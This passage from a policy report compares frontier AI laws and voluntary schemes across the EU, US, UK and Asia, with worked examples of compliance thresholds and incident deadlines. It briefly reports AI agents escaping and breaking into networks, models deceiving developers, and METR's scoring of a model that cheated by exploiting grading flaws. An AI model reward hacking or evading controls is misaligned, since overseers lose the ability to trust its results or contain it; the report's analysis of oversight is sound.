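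Under a voluntary regime, the government can therefore still stop a release if it has another law to use. The two measures do not formally conflict, because the order's disclaimer covers only its own testing section and a separate clause leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. However, the episode lacked a published standard. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process for doing so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

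The UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost access. If allies built a model together in the United States, a similar letter could deny the partners' own scientists access to it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after the summer's escapes by AI agents, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, which a separate order of the same day told federal agencies to adopt. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the Accord. Each company commits to four layers of control:

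1. Internal controls that track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with attention to cyberattack and to biological and chemical threats. These controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
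4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so in principle it covers models that a company uses only internally. The review in Executive Order 14409, by contrast, centers on a planned release.

The Accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. If an outside auditor found that Heron's monitoring missed one agent session in ten, the board committee would have to ensure that the company fixed it. But the Accord sets no deadline or penalty and does not require the company to show the finding to a regulator. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored its auditor might face a claim under ordinary consumer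 law for deceiving customers.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring compares the Accord with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 and regards it as a lighter approach than the June order. The firm also sees a possible antitrust problem, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

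On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the group's role as consultation and coordination, and mentions no new power over companies.

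### The binding laws of three states

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The ten thousand chips assumed earlier would need almost four months to reach that threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heron, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of California's. Because of the revenue test, a government laboratory with little income would avoid the heavier duties, however capable its models were.

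A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As under the EU's Code, the developer decides how much of that risk is acceptable. The law protects whistleblowers who report such dangers.

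California's rules on models kept in-house go further than the Code, which sets no Model Report deadline for such models. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

California's rules on reporting incidents are weaker than the Code's. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. If a developer's agent broke into another company's network and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report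 it in California. The Code calls for developers to report a serious breach of that kind within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version broadly follows California's thresholds and duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which could face a fine of €600 million in the EU.

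Illinois's SB 315 adds annual safety audits from 2028. Audits matter because an outsider has to look inside a company to find out whether it keeps the promises in its published framework. The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and California addressed this in October 2026 with laws that, as Crowell & Moring report, create a process for validating AI auditors. Companies could also use validated auditors for the third layer of the Accord, which would give the voluntary scheme a standard it now lacks.

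SB 53 also contains a clause that allies could borrow. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with California's reporting rule, but breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. This is a one-way form of mutual recognition, and the strictness condition prevents developers from choosing an easier rule.

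However, the clause covers only incident reports, and the duty to publish a framework still applies. Only federal standards qualify, so complying with the EU's Code would not count. The two voluntary federal schemes, Executive Order 14409 and the Accord, would be of little use here because neither requires incident reports.

### Preemption after the November elections

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is known as preemption. The administration has tried to achieve some of this effect without a statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill with the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill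 'Unfixable'* (2026).

xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. In July the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. None of this has produced a federal statute, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

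Congress is debating how much room a federal AI law should leave the states. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House draft in June. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year preemption of state laws. On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

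Trahan has since proposed reversing the effect of that clause. Her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. For example, if Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could lose its 72-hour rule under a ban on further state obligations. Under a floor, New York would keep its rule, while a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its deadline to 15. Allies might agree on a similar common minimum for a shared project.

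The November elections improved the floor's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control of both chambers in January. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. Politico reported that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. As of late November, she had not released the full text.

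The new majority is still too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A federal floor would therefore need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature.

Industry objects that a federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small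 firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

That objection is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. California's law, New York's law, the failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the same compute threshold. The state texts place their heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which can afford to meet the strictest deadline everywhere.

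A harder problem with a federal floor is deciding whether a state law or the federal law is more protective. A state might require a report within 72 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows 15 days but covers every serious break-in. Congress would have to compare the laws duty by duty or name someone to decide.

States may act again before Congress does. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before the elections. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, has won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He said in the December debate that a three-year freeze would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

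## British testing without a frontier AI law, and what joint tests have shown

Britain has no frontier AI law, while American legislatures are arguing over whose should prevail. Britain's main safeguard is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the civil service that tests models before release if their developers agree. AISI cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British regulators also have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

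The laws that apply mostly govern how AI is used. A hospital that uses a model to read scans, for example, must obey the rules on medical devices and patient data. A minister defended the current approach on these grounds in the Commons in May 2026 and also pointed to new powers over chatbots, according to the parliamentary transcripts on Westminster Brief. But under current law, Heron's developer could release the model in Britain on 1 September 2027 without telling AISI that it existed.

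### From safety to security

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He launched the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would test AI models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

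The promise of testing before release depended on the companies' cooperation from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of what the companies had agreed at the summit.

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The science and technology department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change, which was true of its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kyle warned in a letter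 to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them.

The narrower remit limits how much other governments could use AISI's tests. Its findings on biological weapons or hacking could be useful to the European Commission, but developers who follow the EU's Code must also look for risks to fundamental rights. The Commission would have to get evidence on discrimination elsewhere.

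### The bill that has not arrived

Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed competing priorities for the lack of a bill more than a year later. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the human rights committee called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions a series of private members' bills, but these rarely become law without government support. As of early December 2026, the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

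The government's tone has changed, however. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now sits in the cabinet, said in October that it would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it to deal with loss of control, and would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported.

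That bill mainly covers the organisations that AI might attack. It would make providers of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and would bring data centres into its scope, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If Heron's agents broke into a water company, the company would have to report the attack, but Heron's developer would not have to unless ministers added that duty.

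### Ten gaps and a regulator

A Commons committee set out a much fuller scheme on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but says plainly that it "is not a regulator". The committee identifies ten gaps:

- Before release, Britain has no definition of unacceptable harm, no statutory right of access to models, no independent check on developers' claims and no requirement for evidence that a model is safe.
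- During development, it has too few controls on training, containment and internal use.
- When something goes wrong, it has no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a model, and it offers weak routes to compensation and weak protection for whistleblowers.
- For models that anyone can download and copy, it has too few safeguards before a release that nobody can reverse.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

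Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The EU's Code lets developers set their own limits, which is probably its largest gap. The British plan would fill that gap, although the committee has not proposed any limits. It would also cover models that a developer never sells, which matters for a government project.

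Keeping the tester separate from the regulator may help because companies may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. The separation would be only partial, though, because a developer would know that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator.

A larger difficulty, which the committee acknowledges, is that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but would find it hard to pause a training run in Texas. If allies put a shared project's main data centre in Britain, the machines would be within the regulator's jurisdiction.

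### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the danger that AI companies would automate the building of their next models. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and read parts of it to senior MPs on 30 November.

According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build new models. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for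 global action* reported.

AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster.

Burnham responded with a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI can evidently get a prime minister's attention within a day, but it still has no means of acting on its own warning.

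### Is testing by agreement enough?

The best argument for the British approach is that it produced tests when the law did not. AISI was already testing models in 2024, before the EU's duties for frontier developers applied. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, which very few other bodies could do. The European Commission had a statute but was still negotiating for access to Mythos in May. This comparison is slightly unfair to the Commission, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

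Voluntary testing is also easy to change. If models acquire a new ability, AISI can write a new test without waiting for Parliament to amend a law. And a company that trusts the testers may share things with them that it would hesitate to give a regulator, such as a version of a model without safety filters or early warning of a release.

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) argues for expertise with the example of Britain's early factory laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, which has some $10 million a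 year. The factory example is a good argument for hiring inspectors, but AISI has no equivalent of the 1833 inspectors' power to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

That weakness became visible on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, though American testing organisations had it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew largely on the Financial Times, described this as the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. However, at about the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

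Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Washington had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. If the reports are right, goodwill between AISI and the companies was not enough to guarantee access, because Washington could block it. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following what the Cabinet Office called work with developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office did not name the models.

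A British access law would have helped only to a limited extent. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company facing a conflicting request from Washington might withhold the model from British customers. Allies in a shared project could secure access more directly by writing each partner's right to test into the founding agreement, before anyone has a model to withhold.

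AISI is also less accountable than a regulator might be. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained in September that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs were away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, said this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament. The dispute is minor, but apart from parliamentary scrutiny, the public has few ways to find out how AISI chooses its tests or what it does when a company disagrees with the results.

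### When London and Washington tested the same models

Mutual recognition of test results makes sense only if competent testers reach similar conclusions about the same model. In the summer of 2024, the British institute shared test results with its American counterpart, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*. That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains.

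In November and December 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the results are still informative because each institute used its own tests. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The British institute used 47, some public and some private. The British scores below are for the challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Each institute compared the new model with the best of several existing ones.

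| New model | US tests: new model / best existing model | UK tests: new model / best existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% / 35% | 36% / 29% |
| o1 | 45% / 35% | 36% / 46% |

In both joint tests, the US and UK institutes disagreed about whether the new model was better at hacking. The US institute's results suggested that o1 had raised the danger of cyberattack, while the UK institute's suggested that it had not.

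Neither institute necessarily made a mistake. On 40 challenges, the difference between 45% and 35% is four successes. If the challenges were a random sample of hacking tasks, the margin of error on a score of 45% would be about 15 percentage points either way. The choice of tasks also matters. Three of o1's successes in the American set were cryptography puzzles that no comparison model had solved, so a set with fewer such puzzles would have made o1 look less impressive.

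These results therefore provide little evidence about whether two laboratories would get the same answer from the same test. They do show that "our partner has tested it for hacking" is too vague a basis for recognition. The partners would have to agree on a set of tasks large enough that a handful of puzzles could not decide the outcome.

### The same test in different laboratories

An international network of AI institutes has studied the tests themselves. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it had been given. The network reported that even small differences in method could change the results.

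The second exercise tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore led testers from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others.

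The testers also compared marking by human reviewers with marking by another AI model, and found that the AI marker's reliability varied. This complicates recognition, because a laboratory that tested only in English might pass a model that helps a fraudster who writes in Telugu, and one that relied on an AI marker might miss harmful answers.

In the third exercise, in 2025, much the same group tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still immature.

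Anyone running such a test must choose how many attempts to allow. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries, and each try is independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten will see at least one success 65% of the time. Ten attempts is more realistic for a criminal who can keep trying, but a laboratory that wants to compare models with fewer runs may prefer one. Partners could agree on either number, provided that they all used the same one.

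Britain has tried to spread common methods. It planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' meeting in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada among the intended partners. The United States, the more important partner for testing frontier models, was not listed as a participant in the second or third joint testing exercise.

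### One model, three measurements

Even one evaluator running one set of tests can get very different results. In June 2026 the non-profit METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

The figures are time horizons. METR gives a model many tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours.

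Cheating means getting the points without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks the work. A tester can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. An invented example illustrates the effect of this choice. A model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 40 and failing in 20. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

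| How the tester scores cheating | Invented model's success rate | Invented model's time horizon | METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | about 11 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 40 of 60, or 67% | 32 hours | 71 hours |
| As success | 80 of 100, or 80% | 64 hours | over 270 hours |

In the middle row, 40 successes and 20 failures give odds of two to one at 16 hours, and the odds fall to even at 32 hours. The model behaves identically in all three rows.

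METR considered none of its three results robust. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long, so the two higher figures rely heavily on extrapolation. Still, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every five months, roughly the pace that AISI found for cyber tasks in February, that would be nearly two years of progress.

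Each way of scoring is reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure, since the job did not get done. Someone worried about loss of control might take cheating more seriously than an honest success, because a model that can defeat the marking program may also be able to defeat other controls. Leaving out runs in which the model cheated avoids rewarding or punishing the cheating, but it can discard much of the evidence from the hardest tasks.

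Two allies could pass identical laws that place the strictest duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, but only one might end up regulating GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first counts cheating as failure, it measures the model at 11.3 hours and exempts it. If the second excludes the attempts in which the model cheated, it gets 71 hours from the same test records and applies the full set of duties.

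No current frontier law uses a time horizon as its threshold. The AI Act and the American state laws start from training compute, which avoids this problem. But the Commission's power to designate models, the NSA's secret benchmark and the risk tiers in the EU's Code all depend on capability, so they need a rule for how to treat cheating.

The safest way for allies to recognise each other's tests would be to share the full records of each run along with the final score. A partner that disagreed about what counted as cheating could then rescore the records without repeating the test. Sharing would be harder for tests involving biological weapons or hacking, where the records may be dangerous or classified.

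### From a result to a decision

Joint tests can lead a company to fix a fault. In September 2025 OpenAI described tests of its ChatGPT Agent by the American and British institutes. The American institute found two new security flaws that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

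OpenAI had good reason to fix those flaws, since they were easy to fix and would have embarrassed the company if criminals had found them first. The joint tests don't show what a developer would do if the remedy were to delay a valuable model by six months or cancel it. If AISI and CAISI agreed that Heron could plan most of an attack on a hospital, AISI could warn the developer and ministers but could not stop the release. The European Commission could restrict the same model, so governments that agree on a test result can still make opposite decisions about the release.

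## The requirements side by side

European, American and British rules cover many of the same duties but differ in which models they apply to, how much they require and whether anyone can enforce them. The table below compares them as of early December 2026. Italics mark anything that depends on a promise or a voluntary scheme. In the EU column, they mark details found only in the voluntary Code of Practice.

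The state entries describe large developers' duties and follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

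The British column includes the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024.

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois | US federal schemes | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | *Secret hacking benchmark; Accord covers six companies* | None |
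| Published framework | *Full copy to the AI Office; public summary where needed* | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, from 2028 | None | *Seoul commitments* |
| Risk assessment | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | *Hacking test; company controls* | *AISI tests; Seoul commitments* |
| Outside testing | *Yes, with two exceptions* | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Same, plus yearly compliance audit from 2028 | *Government tests; outside auditor* | *AISI tests* |
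| Security of model weights | Yes, *against a minimum level of attacker* | Follow own published practices | Same as California | Same, from 2028 | No specific duty | *Seoul commitments* |
| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; *2 to 15 days* | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | None | None |
| Internal use before release | *Tests during training* | Risk summaries every three months | Same as California | Same as California | *Company controls during training* | *Seoul commitments* |
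| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under a general EU directive | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | None | General employment law |
| Power to halt | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None | None | None in the schemes, but export law served in June 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | None | None |

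No jurisdiction is strictest on every duty. The EU covers more models and has much larger fines, but the American states make developers publish more and report regularly on models they keep in-house. The states' security duty is weaker than it looks, because a developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights and then keep to that description, so it can comply while promising little protection.

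New York's rules may become stricter. Its regulator can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### South Korea, Japan and Canada

Three other likely partners differ just as widely. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies its safety duties from 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same threshold the American states use. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised at least a year without fines.

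Japan, in its AI Promotion Act of 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The act lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but provides for no fines. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers four statutes for South Korea and three sets of principles or guidelines for Japan, which reflects the countries' different approaches.

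Canada has no frontier AI law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code from 2023 and general laws such as privacy law.

### The CSIS comparison

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a similar comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers developments up to June 2026. It checks nine documents against the same list of measures. Six are state bills: the three in the table, California's vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a legislative proposal from Anthropic.

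CSIS finds four measures, which it calls pillars, in all nine documents: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all also call for security measures.

They diverge on what the rules should cover. CSIS identifies four differences:

- Who has duties. SB 1047 would have bound computing centres and auditors as well as developers.
- How large a model must be.
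- Which risks count. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights to the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that most American bills cover.
- How much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The American bills set high minimum numbers of deaths or dollars, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption and environmental damage.

There was no agreement on outside evaluation either. Legislators removed it from the California and New York bills before they became law. CSIS describes Illinois as the state that kept it, but Illinois requires the auditor to check only whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, not to test the model.

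The four pillars are weaker evidence of agreement among governments than nine documents might suggest. Two of the nine are company promises or proposals, one is a bill that failed, and two have not yet passed. The three state laws also define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, because New York and Illinois followed California. CSIS acknowledges that the same companies, academics and campaigners influenced most of the texts, and describes the shared measures as a "minimum common denominator".

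Publication is one of the four pillars, but the rules for it differ. Californian law requires companies to publish a framework on their websites. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers under the Code publish summaries when these are needed to reduce risk, and some models are exempt.

CSIS also gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the legislature's final text sets 72 hours. CSIS puts the start of California's law in January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the correct date, 1 January 2026.

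### Two models under each law

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains one model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and another with 3 × 10^26.

| Jurisdiction | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | Not a frontier model | Frontier model with the full set of duties |
| South Korea | Below the compute threshold | Above the compute threshold |
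| US federal schemes | Compute makes no difference | Compute makes no difference |
| UK, Japan, Canada | No frontier threshold | No frontier threshold |

The smaller model could cross the threshold without a new training run from scratch. The state laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, so another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of such training would bring the model to 1.1 × 10^26.

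Many models fall between the European and American thresholds. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI of about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three above 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

A developer's revenue also affects whether it can be fined. If a non-profit laboratory with little income trained the larger model, the three states would still require it to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so the laboratory would not risk those fines by ignoring these duties.

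### One stolen model

The second example takes place in March 2028, when all three state laws apply in full. The company sells its larger model in the EU, the three states and Britain. On 6 March it discovers that outsiders have copied the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt.

If the company follows the Code, it must report the theft of the weights to the EU's AI Office by 11 March. The Act itself requires a report without undue delay. None of the three states requires a report at this point, because their laws count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The federal schemes and Britain set no deadline, though general laws on cybersecurity or personal data might require other reports.

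Two weeks later, the thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company learns of this at 9 a.m. on 20 March.

| Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An appropriate authority, such as the police, under the state laws, if more lives are in imminent danger | 21 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | 23 March, 9 a.m. |
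| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 March, 9 a.m. |
| The EU's AI Office | 30 March, or 22 March if the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 April |
| US federal authorities and AISI | No deadline in the frontier rules |

Of these authorities, only the AI Office must be told about the theft before someone gets hurt. Once the patient has died, New York and Illinois will usually be told sooner than the AI Office. Either system would leave a gap if allies adopted it, but the gap in the American system is more serious, because a warning in the two weeks between the theft and the attack could still help hospitals prepare.

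The states could close this gap without inventing a new concept. California's whistleblower rules already use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts of weights that result in property damage. That definition still wouldn't cover a theft until it caused damage, so a shared project would need a duty to report the theft itself.

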